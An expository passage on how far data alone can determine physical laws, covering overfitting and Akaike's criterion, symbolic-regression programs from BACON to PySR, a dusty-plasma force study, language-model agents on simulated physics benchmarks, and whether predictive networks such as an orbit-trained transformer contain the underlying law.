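A model can also fit the data better and predict worse. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, imagines a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. You could conclude that it comes at about noon, or that it cycles through exactly these three times. The second conclusion fits perfectly but will probably be wrong tomorrow. Statisticians call this overfitting. A model with enough free parameters fits the accidents in the data as well as the pattern. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, retell the story of Enrico Fermi asking the physicist Freeman Dyson how many parameters a new theory had. When Dyson said five, Fermi answered that his friend John von Neumann could fit an elephant with four and make it wriggle its trunk with five.

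In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much a parameter should cost. Let L be the likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data actually seen. Someone who tunes a parameter to one set of data makes that set look more probable than the true value would, by ½ in log L on average. On a fresh set of data the tuned value does worse than the true one, by another ½. The original fit therefore flatters the model by 1 for each parameter, and Akaike's criterion is to choose the model with the highest

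log L − d,

where d is the number of parameters. (The logarithm is the natural one.)

Norton compares two models of 100 coin tosses. One has no free parameter and assumes that the coin is fair. Its log-likelihood (log L) is 100 × log ½ = −69.31 for any sequence of heads and tails. The other sets the chance of heads to whatever value fits the tosses best.

| Heads in 100 | Fair coin, log L | Fitted coin, log L | Fitted coin, log L − 1 | Choose |
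|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −69.31 | −68.81 | −69.81 | Fair |
| 42 | −69.31 | −68.03 | −69.03 | Fitted |

The fitted coin always has the higher likelihood on the tosses it was fitted to. But on the tosses that gave 55 heads, the 42 per cent coin has a log L of −72.23, much lower than the fair coin's. With the penalty, the fair coin scores better whenever the number of heads is between 43 and 57.

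This test is lenient, because a fair coin gives a result outside that range about 13 per cent of the time, and the criterion then favours an unneeded parameter. By the same rule, the 2025 case for changing dark energy looked excellent, since its drop of 21 in χ² raises log L by 10.5, against a penalty of 2. But Akaike's penalty protects only against chance errors of the expected size, not against a faulty calibration like the one in the supernova data.

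Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, argued that data can show what form a curve should take, because Akaike's criterion uses them to estimate how well each form will predict. Philosophers had usually held that simplicity or background theory has to decide. Forster and Sober thought the criterion also explained why scientists are right to prefer simple and unified theories, as in the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus.

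Norton thinks they went too far. Akaike's problem is to find a true relation in noisy data, and noise was not the issue between Ptolemy and Copernicus. The derivation also assumes that the truth lies somewhere in the family of curves under test, and it does not imply that nature is simple. The criterion is also easy to game. If someone fits a model with two parameters, fixes the second at its best value, and presents the result as a one-parameter model, it fits exactly as well with half the penalty. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* answers that one should compare only models that one had some reason to consider before seeing the data. That seems right, but it means that data can favour one form over another only among forms that somebody has listed for other reasons.

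Many large neural networks have more parameters than data points and still predict well. Hansen and Succi note that no systematic theory explains why.

### Corrections too small to see

A model can also pass every test within the range of its data and fail outside it. The momentum of a body is mv in Newton's mechanics and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) in relativity. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, the two differ by one part in 200 million, but at nine tenths of the speed of light they differ by a factor of 2.3. Someone who fits a formula to measurements of slow bodies will find mv and have no reason to doubt it.

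Relativity moves the point of a planet's orbit closest to the Sun forward by an extra angle of about 6π(v/c)² radians per orbit, where v is the planet's speed and c is the speed of light. Tycho could measure a direction to two arcminutes, so the last column of this table gives the time the orbit would need to turn by that much.

| Planet | Speed (km/s) | (v/c)² | Extra advance per century (arcseconds) | Time to reach two arcminutes |
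|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 47.9 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 280 years |
| Earth | 29.8 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 | 3,100 years |
| Mars | 24.1 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.35 | 8,900 years |
| Neptune | 5.4 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0008 | 15 million years |

Even these times are too short, because the closest point of a nearly circular orbit is much harder to locate than the planet itself. To see the effect in a single orbit of Mercury, an astronomer would have to measure the orbit's direction to a tenth of an arcsecond. Le Verrier could detect it only because the shifts add up over hundreds of orbits. No learner could have extracted relativity from Tycho's tables, because measurement errors hid the effect. With better tables, a learner would have found an anomaly, but Vulcan or Hall's altered exponent could also have explained it.

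### The cost of searching

Even when the data are good enough to determine a law, finding it may take too long. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, considered systems that change partly at random, such as an atom disturbed by its surroundings. In the classical version, the system has some probability of being in each of its possible states, and a table of rates, L, fixes how the probabilities change. An experimenter can't observe L directly. The best possible data are snapshots, each a table E that converts the starting probabilities into those after a time t. Since E = e^(Lt), finding L means taking a logarithm.

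A table like E can have many logarithms. Similarly, if a wheel in one photograph is a quarter of a turn further on than in the last, it may have made a quarter of a turn, or one and a quarter, or two and a quarter. A large system can have many such unknown numbers of full turns, and only some combinations of them give a table L with valid rates, since a rate of passing from one state to another can't be negative. With 50 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to try.

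Cubitt and colleagues proved that this search can be as hard as a puzzle called 1-in-3-SAT, which gives you many groups of three yes-or-no variables and asks you to set them so that every group contains exactly one yes. They showed how to turn any such puzzle into a snapshot that has a valid L exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A proposed solution is easy to check. But a method that always found one in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows only as some fixed power of the puzzle's size, would solve every other problem with easily checked solutions in polynomial time too. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, though nobody has proved this. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. The hardness result holds for quantum and classical systems, for any number of snapshots, and for measurements with some error.

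The NP-hardness result of Cubitt and colleagues rules out less than their paper's title suggests. A problem is NP-hard if its worst cases are hard, and they constructed their hard cases from puzzles. They remark that the systems physicists meet are "typically much easier to analyse", and they ask whether some physical principle excludes the hard ones. The search is practical for small systems. *The Complexity of Relating Quantum Channels to Master Equations* (2009), a companion paper, gives a method that always finds the right answer and is efficient as long as the number of states stays fixed. The proof also does not rule out methods that are slower than polynomial but far faster than trying every combination.

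The most important limitation is that L may be any table of rates. Cubitt and colleagues say they do not confine themselves to fundamental theories, where other considerations may simplify the equations. A physicist who requires a symmetry before looking at the data has far fewer tables to search.

A quantum model that reproduces a table of measurements perfectly is trivial to find if each prepared state gets its own dimension, but such a model overfits and predicts nothing new. The useful task is to find the smallest model that fits. *Learning optimal quantum models is NP-hard* (2015) shows that this task is NP-hard.

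### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, considered how much an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could learn from very little data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), he claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame, though only as a hypothesis and "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". His point was that people use data very wastefully. The only theoretical limit is that each new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability.

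A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023, taking the claim to be about what the frames make probable. Under Newton's law of gravity, masses attract one another, so titotal asked whether a camera could detect this attraction between two apples. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second per second. Alone in empty space, they would take about 1.2 days to meet. (The post gives five days because its figure for the acceleration is ten times too small.) In three frames of ordinary video, which last a fifteenth of a second, each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of this attraction.

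The camera shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, titotal argues, that counts against the idea that masses attract. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, than to suppose an unseen body 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture. The inverse-square law can't be inferred from the footage either, since gravity weakens by only three parts in ten million over a metre. Relativistic effects are far too small to detect. For an apple that has fallen one metre, (v/c)² is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the correction to its position is smaller than a proton.

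Yudkowsky's defenders answer with the theory of ideal induction that the story itself invokes. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. It then predicts by weighted vote, so shorter programs count more. The defenders guess that general relativity and quantum theory together would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few pictures contain megabytes, so they argue that the pictures should provide ample data to pick out those theories.

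But the program has to produce the pictures, so it must also describe a planet, an apple, a camera and where the camera is pointing. That description probably takes far more bits than the laws do, so a program with the wrong laws and a shorter description of the scene could easily be shorter overall. To make a related point, titotal illustrated the post with computer graphics of an apple and some grass, drawn by software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

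Much of the dispute comes from confusing having a theory on the list with having evidence for it. Suppose the shortest program using general relativity is 100 bits longer than the shortest one using Newton's law. Its weight is then smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A new frame changes that ratio only if the two programs give the frame different probabilities. For a falling apple they predict the same pixels, so the ratio stays the same however many frames are added. Some defenders suspect that general relativity is the shorter of the two for a mind that already knows the geometry of curved spaces. The ratio would then favour general relativity, but still not because of the frames of the apple.

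Yudkowsky's literal claim is therefore true of an ideal reasoner, but the apple is irrelevant because general relativity was on the list, along with every other program, before the first frame. titotal is right about evidence. The list has some 10²⁴⁰⁰ programs of one kilobyte alone, too many for any physical machine to work through, so a real superintelligence would need some reason to think of general relativity. Einstein's reason was a conflict between two theories that rested on centuries of experiments, and three frames of an apple don't contain those experiments.

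### What a preference for simplicity adds

Any method of learning from data must prefer some explanations to others that fit equally well, or it could predict nothing. Researchers in machine learning call these preferences the method's inductive bias. The usual preference is for simplicity, and how simple an explanation is depends on the vocabulary used to state it.

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, scores formulas much as Schmidhuber does, by their length plus the length of the corrections. A formula with k symbols of n different kinds has length k log n. If the vocabulary includes the tangent, tan x has two symbols of two kinds, so its length is 2 log 2, or 1.4. Without the tangent, you have to write the same function as sin x / cos x, which has five symbols of four kinds and a length of 5 log 4, or 6.9. The data then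 have to favour it 256 times as strongly to make up the difference.

On the question of which vocabulary to use, Norton answers that simplicity stands in for facts about the subject. For gravity, one such fact might be that an influence spreading evenly from a point in three-dimensional space is shared out over a sphere of area 4πr², so its strength falls as 1/r². This geometry is a reason to prefer an exponent of exactly 2 to Hall's 2.00000016. On Mercury's orbit alone, Akaike's criterion would have favoured Hall's law over Newton's, but not over Einstein's equations, which removed the same misfit without an extra parameter.

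A preference for simple structures can also mislead. Astronomers kept to steady circular motion, about the simplest motion there is, for well over a thousand years. Their preference was reasonable, but they considered too few simple motions. Kepler could replace the circle with an ellipse because Greek geometers had already studied ellipses, and Planck similarly drew on the theory of heat. Even in data-first discovery, then, mathematics supplies most of the forms that people try. Measurements can pick out the best of these forms, and a misfit that persists, as Kepler's eight arcminutes did, is a sign that the right one is not yet among them.

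## What laws has machine learning found in data?

Kepler considered dozens of shapes for the orbit of Mars and did all the calculations by hand. In symbolic regression, a computer does the calculations and can try a hundred million formulas. People still choose which quantities to relate, which symbols the formulas can use, and how to weigh a close fit against a short formula. Disputes over what machines have discovered are mostly about how much of the answer people had already supplied through those choices.

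### How a computer searches for a formula

A program combines variables (columns of data), constants, and operations such as addition, multiplication and the square root into candidate formulas. It compares each formula with the data and keeps those that fit well.

BACON, a program Patrick Langley wrote in the late 1970s, used a few rules of thumb. If two columns of data rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. It stopped when a column was constant. The table shows these rules applied to modern figures, with distances a as multiples of the Earth's and periods T in years.

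| Planet | a | T | a/T | a²/T | a³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 0.2408 | 1.608 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 0.6152 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program divides them. The ratio a/T falls as a rises, so it multiplies the two and gets a²/T. That column rises while a/T falls, so it multiplies again, and a³/T² is constant. This is Kepler's third law. (Jupiter's 1.001 is not a rounding error. Jupiter weighs about a thousandth as much as the Sun, and in Newton's theory the ratio exceeds 1 by about that much. A program content with "nearly constant" discards the table's only clue to the planets' masses.)

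These rules can find only products and powers. For more general formulas, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Ten symbols make 10⁴ strings of length four and 10²⁰ of length twenty. Modern programs therefore start with random formulas, mutate and recombine them, and keep those that fit best. A useful change often makes the fit worse at first, so the program has to keep some poor formulas for a while. PySR, an open-source program by the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer, evolves separate populations of formulas and lets the best ones move between them, according to Quanta Magazine.

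The program also has to decide when a formula is good enough. Here are four candidates for T, fitted to the six planets above and then tested on Uranus, which is 19.19 times as far from the Sun as Earth is.

| Formula for T | Symbols | Worst error on the six planets | Year of Uranus (actually 84.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 68% | 19.2 |
| a × a | 3 | 209% | 368 |
| a × √a | 4 | 0.05% | 84.1 |
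| Fifth-degree polynomial in a | 21 | 0 | about −620 |

The polynomial has six constants, so it can pass through all six points, but it predicts a year of minus 600 years for Uranus. PySR guards against such overfitting by scoring each formula on how much accuracy it gains for the complexity it adds (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*). Changing a × a to a × √a adds one symbol and removes nearly all the error, while the next seventeen symbols remove only another 0.05 per cent.

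How to measure a formula's length and accuracy is partly a matter of taste. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo built a rival program that takes its preferences from the equations on Wikipedia, so it tries a plus sign before a hyperbolic cosine, and then chooses whichever formula compresses the data most. With clean data, the program always recovered the equation that had generated them, but above a certain level of noise it never did, because many formulas then fitted equally well.

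### From BACON to AI Feynman

Douglas Hofstadter and two colleagues objected in 1992 that BACON's success depended on being given only the relevant numbers, already in the right form. Kepler had to work out for himself that the period and the average distance were the quantities to compare. The table above has the same fault because it leaves out each planet's brightness, size and number of moons.

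In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson answered part of this objection with Eureqa, a program that could pick the few variables that mattered from more than a dozen. It evolved formulas alongside a set of test points, keeping the points that were hard to fit. From motion-tracking data it recovered the equations of a double pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that it needed no prior knowledge of physics, but in 2012 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that its method of scoring formulas already contained Newton's second law and a standard formulation of mechanics.

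SINDy (2016), by Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz, finds equations without the genetic algorithms used by earlier methods. It starts with a library of perhaps a thousand functions, finds the combination that predicts best, deletes the least useful terms and repeats until only a handful remain. This is fast, but it can only find terms that are already in the library.

AI Feynman (2020), by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, breaks a large search into smaller ones. The program trains a neural network to imitate the data, then tests the network for properties such as symmetry and separability. If doubling one variable always doubles the answer, whatever the values of the others, that variable can be separated out as a factor. With ten symbols, there are 10¹² possible strings of length twelve, but a search for two formulas of length six covers only two million. *Celestial Machine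 Learning* (2023) applied the program to the orbit of Mars and recovered its flatness, its relation to the Sun and its equation.

### Newton's gravity, found again

The best-known rediscovery is by Lemos and colleagues, who used the paths of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour steps from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first thirty years and tested on the last three.

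Running symbolic regression directly on the orbits would have taken far too long, so they worked in two stages. First they trained a neural network to predict each body's acceleration. The network calculated a force for every pair, added up the forces on each body and divided by a number standing for its mass. They did not give it the masses, so it had to learn them along with the force. Then they gave PySR 500 samples of the learned force and allowed it only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Of the more than a hundred million candidates it tried, the highest-scoring formula was Newton's, with a force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

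The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell from about 9 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's mass cancels out of the equation for its own motion, so it can be estimated only from the body's effect on others.

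Much of Newton's mechanics was built into the network. It could only produce equal and opposite forces between pairs of bodies, as his third law requires, and it converted them to accelerations using his second law. It received only the differences between positions, and random rotations during training led it to treat all directions alike. PySR also received the distance between the bodies as an input. Lemos and colleagues say the method would not have worked without such assumptions. The data also depended on Newton's law. NASA's HORIZONS system calculates positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the program recovered the law from paths that the same law, with Einstein's corrections, had already smoothed.

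In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) retraced the path from Kepler to Newton using data on planets, exoplanets and binary stars. Their program recovered Kepler's third law and, for binary stars, the more exact version that includes both bodies' masses. But nobody measures the force on a planet, so they calculated it from the orbit with Newton's second law. The program's first result, that the force is 4π²mR/T² for a planet of mass m at distance R with orbital period T, was the same formula they had used to calculate the force data. Astronomers also generally calculate the masses of binary stars by applying Newton's law of gravitation to their orbits, which makes the agreement there less impressive.

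None of these programs chose its own variables. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, tried to automate that step. They simulated the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, week by week through Copernicus's lifetime, and trained a network to compress this information into a few internal numbers. Two numbers were enough. Each was a combination of the angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun, and each changed at a constant rate. The network had therefore found the Sun-centred description without being given it. However, the simulated planets moved at constant speed on perfect circles, so the test left out the elliptical orbits and varying speeds that Kepler spent years working out.

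### Formulas that nobody had before

A rediscovery shows that a method can reach a known answer, and its users can keep adjusting the method until it does. When they search for a new formula, they have no known answer to compare the result with, so they can't tell when to stop adjusting.

*OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes a system that searches for laws in which something is maximised or minimised. On 99 test problems derived from physics, it ranked the possible outcomes perfectly in 88 when the outcomes were discrete and in 78 when they were continuous. Ma, Liang and Zhu then applied it to people's gambling choices and central banks' decisions, where the true law is unknown. It found short formulas that predicted about as well as the strongest rival models, so the formulas are plausible, but this does not show that they are the true laws.

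Cranmer and colleagues found a formula for dark matter using data from a simulation. They trained a network to predict the density at the centre of a clump of dark matter from the properties of neighbouring clumps. As in the solar-system study, the researchers designed the network so that clumps influenced one another in pairs, and its internal signals had to be few enough for symbolic regression to describe. The resulting formula fitted the simulation better than the one cosmologists had designed by hand, and it did better than the network itself on clumps unlike those used in training. The formula is a real improvement and fully a phenomenological law, but programmers had already written the law of gravity into the simulation, and the researchers tested the formula on simulated clumps rather than astronomical observations.

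Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program analysed real measurements of a dozen characteristics of cells in a sheet. It found that a cell's size multiplied by the pressure from its neighbours predicts when the cell will divide, with ten times the accuracy of any single characteristic. The program was still unpublished, so Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, got the same answer and reported that analysis in 2018.

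Some new formulas are less new than they seem. Xia and Zhang offer one for convection, the churning of a fluid heated from below. The Nusselt number Nu compares the heat that the fluid carries with what would pass through it at rest, the Rayleigh number Ra measures how strongly the heating drives the flow, and x is the fraction by which the fluid expands. Their formula is

log(Nu · x) = ⅓ log(Ra · x³) − 1.2,

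and they take it to reveal an overlooked role for x. But ⅓ log x³ is log x, which also appears on the left. It cancels, leaving Nu = 0.063 × Ra^(1/3), a classical law. On a graph the factor x slides each point along the line without bringing it any closer to it, so the fit looks better only because the points are more spread out.

### Forces in a dusty plasma

The strongest new result in physics comes from Emory University in Atlanta. A plasma is a gas whose atoms have split into ions and electrons. Dust grains in it pick up electric charge and push on one another, as in Saturn's rings. Ions streaming past each grain leave a wake behind it, rather as a boat does, and the wake acts on other grains. The force of grain A on grain B can therefore differ from the force of B on A. (Newton's third law survives because the ions carry the missing momentum.)

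In *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues floated 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in argon plasma above an electrode. A magnet kept the spheres circulating, because motionless spheres would have shown the force between them at only a few distances. A sweeping laser sheet and a fast camera recorded every sphere in three dimensions, 200 times a second. The team ran the experiment five times under different conditions.

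They then wrote the horizontal acceleration of each grain as a sum,

acceleration = pushes from the other grains + push from the surroundings − drag × velocity,

and gave each term its own small neural network. The network for pushes between grains received the horizontal distance between two grains, their heights and a label for the size of each. It could not see where in the horizontal plane the pair was, so it had to find the same force everywhere. For the size label the team used a grain's average height, because heavier grains float lower. Designing this structure took more than a year of weekly meetings, according to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025).

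The model accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration in data not used for training. It could predict the total acceleration well and still have errors in the separate terms, so the team calculated each grain's mass in two ways. Two grains at the same height push on each other equally, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much, the other is 2.6 times as heavy. The second, independent method calculated the mass from the drag, using a known formula that involves the grain's diameter. The two sets of masses agreed.

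Theorists had expected the one-sided forces, and the model supplied the first precise values for them. A leading grain attracts the one behind it, while the trailing grain repels the leader. Two other results went against common assumptions:

- **Charge.** The simplest theory makes a grain's charge proportional to its diameter, and so to the cube root of its mass. Yu and colleagues found that charge grows as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, which rises with the gas pressure. A grain eight times as heavy should carry twice the charge. At a power of 0.80 it carries more than five times as much.
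- **Range.** The plasma screens the force, so that it dies away over a certain distance. Theory took this distance to depend only on the plasma, but it was longer for larger grains and varied by almost a factor of three between pairs.

To check that the method had not produced these departures itself, the team simulated grains that obeyed the simple theory, and the model correctly found no departure. The team cannot explain the charge result, since collisions between ions and atoms should push the power below one third. Earlier experiments with vibrating grains had also found that the range grows with size, but the charge result comes from only five runs in one laboratory. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) reports that PNAS gave the paper its Cozzarelli Prize.

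The result is not yet a formula. When the team fitted the standard expression for a screened force to what the network had learned, the fit was systematically off even for grains at equal heights. In a conference abstract, Yu and Burton also describe conditions in which the model fails because the force between two grains depends on other grains nearby, which a sum over pairs cannot represent.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

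In all these studies, people decided what to measure. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, have begun to make that decision, though so far mostly in simulated laboratories.

*Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (Nägele and Marquardt, 2025) presents SciExplorer, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. For a damped double pendulum, the agent was told only that two numbers describe the system's position and that it should find a model reproducing the experiments. In up to 100 steps, it could choose starting positions and speeds, observe the simulated motion, and write code for analysis and plots. It had five attempts at each mechanical system and found the correct model at least once for all but three systems. For waves and fields, it succeeded within six attempts in all but one scenario. A model without tools, shown plots of the same number of randomly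 chosen experiments, could not recover the law in the case tested.

The agent SciExplorer did worst on systems unlike any in the textbooks, such as a particle in an arbitrary force field. Nägele and Marquardt conclude that it relies on its broad knowledge for the other systems. For many of those, then, its task was closer to recognising a known law than to discovering one.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes recognition harder by inventing 22 worlds with unfamiliar physics. In some, gravity fades exponentially or unseen particles pull on the visible ones, and in one the force periodically reverses. The agent places test particles, receives their paths with 5 per cent noise, and can fit candidate laws between rounds. It then submits a program that predicts new paths and an explanation in words. It passes a world if the normalised error is below 0.1 and another language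 model, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the explanation at 0.9 or more against a human-written rubric. The table shows six of the eleven models tested.

| Model | Average explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (open weights) | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
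| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (open weights) | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's models went from solving one of the 22 worlds to solving eight in a single generation, so these scores will soon be out of date. Both leading models did better with experiments they chose than with random ones, whereas the open models did about equally well with either. The best agents failed mainly in worlds where something was hidden, such as an extra kind of particle or an extra dimension, often because they ran too few experiments. One missed a force that varied with time because it had measured at too few moments. GPT-5.5 predicted paths most accurately, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it. *EurekaBench* (2026) tested seven agents on problems such as the flow of ice shelves and likewise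 found that they concentrate on accuracy and fall well short of human scientists on insight.

### Why tests hide the names

If the columns of a data set are labelled "orbital period" and "distance from the Sun", a language model can write down Kepler's third law without using the numbers. A good score may then reflect what the model memorised. Tests can guard against this by using invented laws, or by replacing the labels with x₁ and x₂ and removing the description of the problem.

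The clearest measurement of the difference comes from SRHarness, a system from Tsinghua University. It works on fixed data sets, so it chooses analyses and not experiments. A language model directs the search with a standard set of tools for fitting and testing, and the system stores every candidate formula with its evidence, so that nothing depends on the model's memory of a long conversation. It also controls when the search branches, restarts or ends. (Other systems work in a similar way. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), language models tell PySR which variables and operations to use and offer starting guesses.)

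The test set contains known scientific formulas rearranged into unfamiliar forms, and the score is the share that a system recovers exactly. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, gives the results. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and *SR-Scientist* (2025) describes the previous best system.

| System | Language model | Names and context given | Names and context removed |
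|---|---|---|---|
| SRHarness | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.7% | 73.0% |
| SR-Scientist | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 39.6% |
| Codex | DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | 20.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | – | 68.5% |

Hiding the names cost both specialised systems a little over 20 percentage points. Not all of that was memorised answers. Names also tell a physicist legitimate things, for example that a mass can't be negative or that a force probably weakens with distance, and Kepler knew what his columns meant. Nor is the remaining 73 per cent free of prior physics, because the hidden formulas are still textbook formulas and a model that has seen thousands of them knows which shapes to try. With the same language model, SRHarness recovered more than three times as many disguised formulas as Codex, so a good part of its success came from testing ideas methodically against the numbers. (The same group's MechBench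 asks for the mechanism behind a formula as well, which is harder.)

### How much the data decided

In each of these cases, the framework came from people or from a language model's training text, and the data filled in part of it.

| Result | Supplied in advance | Settled by the data |
|---|---|---|
| BACON, Kepler's third law | The two relevant quantities; products and ratios | The powers 3 and 2 |
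| Lemos and colleagues, gravity | Forces in pairs; Newton's second and third laws; no special place or direction | The inverse square; the masses |
| Yu and colleagues, dusty plasma | Forces in pairs; the form of the drag; no special place in the horizontal plane | The strength and direction of the forces; how charge and range depend on size |
| SciExplorer, simulated systems | The number of coordinates; everything GPT-5 had read | Which kind of model applies; its constants |

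The solar-system study allows a rough estimate of how much the data contributed. Picking one formula out of a hundred million takes about 27 yes-or-no answers, and thirty years of half-hourly positions, more than half a million snapshots, could supply many times that number. But the data were not used to draw up the list of formulas. Even a rough estimate is impossible for language models, because nobody can say how much of a correct guess came from the experiment and how much from a textbook.

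The assumptions built into a model also limit what a search can find. Lemos and colleagues built equal and opposite forces into their network, so it could not have found the one-sided forces of a dusty plasma from any data. Yu and colleagues left that rule out because theory had already led them to expect such forces. Their unexpected results concerned the grains' charge and the range of the force, both of which their networks allowed to vary with grain size.

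## Does a model that predicts well contain the law?

The network that predicted how dust grains move in a plasma did not yield a formula, but its designers had built it with separate parts for different forces, which they could inspect. Many of the best-known AI systems in science have no such parts. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. It then repeats the process from its own predictions to forecast up to ten days ahead. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of small molecules in its chain.

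Shalyt and colleagues credit AlphaFold with an accuracy that surpasses what decades of human effort achieved, and note that systems like GraphCast often beat programs that solve the physical equations. They compare such systems to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek set of gears that predicted eclipses without any theory of gravity.

Physicists know the underlying laws in both cases. They have had equations for moving air since the nineteenth century, so GraphCast replaces a slow calculation with a fast one. Quantum mechanics describes the atoms in a protein, but nobody has a short rule for predicting its shape from its sequence. It is an open question whether training leaves something equivalent to a law in a network's millions of adjustable numbers. This is easiest to study in a system with a short, familiar law, such as a planet's orbit.

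### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems. Each had a star with half to five times the Sun's mass and up to ten planets, with orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. They turned each system into a list of positions, recorded every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word.

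They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next word in a training text of 20 billion words. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

Vafa and colleagues tested what else the network had learned by looking at how it filled gaps in sparse data, which reveals its inductive bias. In Newton's mechanics, the state of the system consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies, and it determines everything that happens next. The researchers invented 100 simple rules that depended only on the state. For each rule, they trained the network a little further on 100 worked examples and recorded its answers for other orbits.

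The test checked whether the transformer gave nearly the same answer for two moments in nearly the same state, and different answers for moments in different states. It did not count right answers, because many rules fit a hundred examples. For comparison, a simple model that received the state directly was given the same test. The transformer did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

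Next they trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, scaled so that the largest force on each planet was 1. The scaling removed the masses, so predicting the forces required only the direction of the Sun and the inverse square of the distance, but the network's predictions were still badly wrong. They then trained it on thousands of other systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. Here r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the masses.

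| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. The network probably does not contain these formulas, since a search fitted to erratic predictions will return erratic results. But they do show that the network's predictions followed no single law. The model that received the state directly gave Newton's law for every sample.

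Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to find a clue to what such networks learn instead. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right ones, which suggests that the networks had kept only as much of the position as they needed to predict the next move.

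### Was the test fair?

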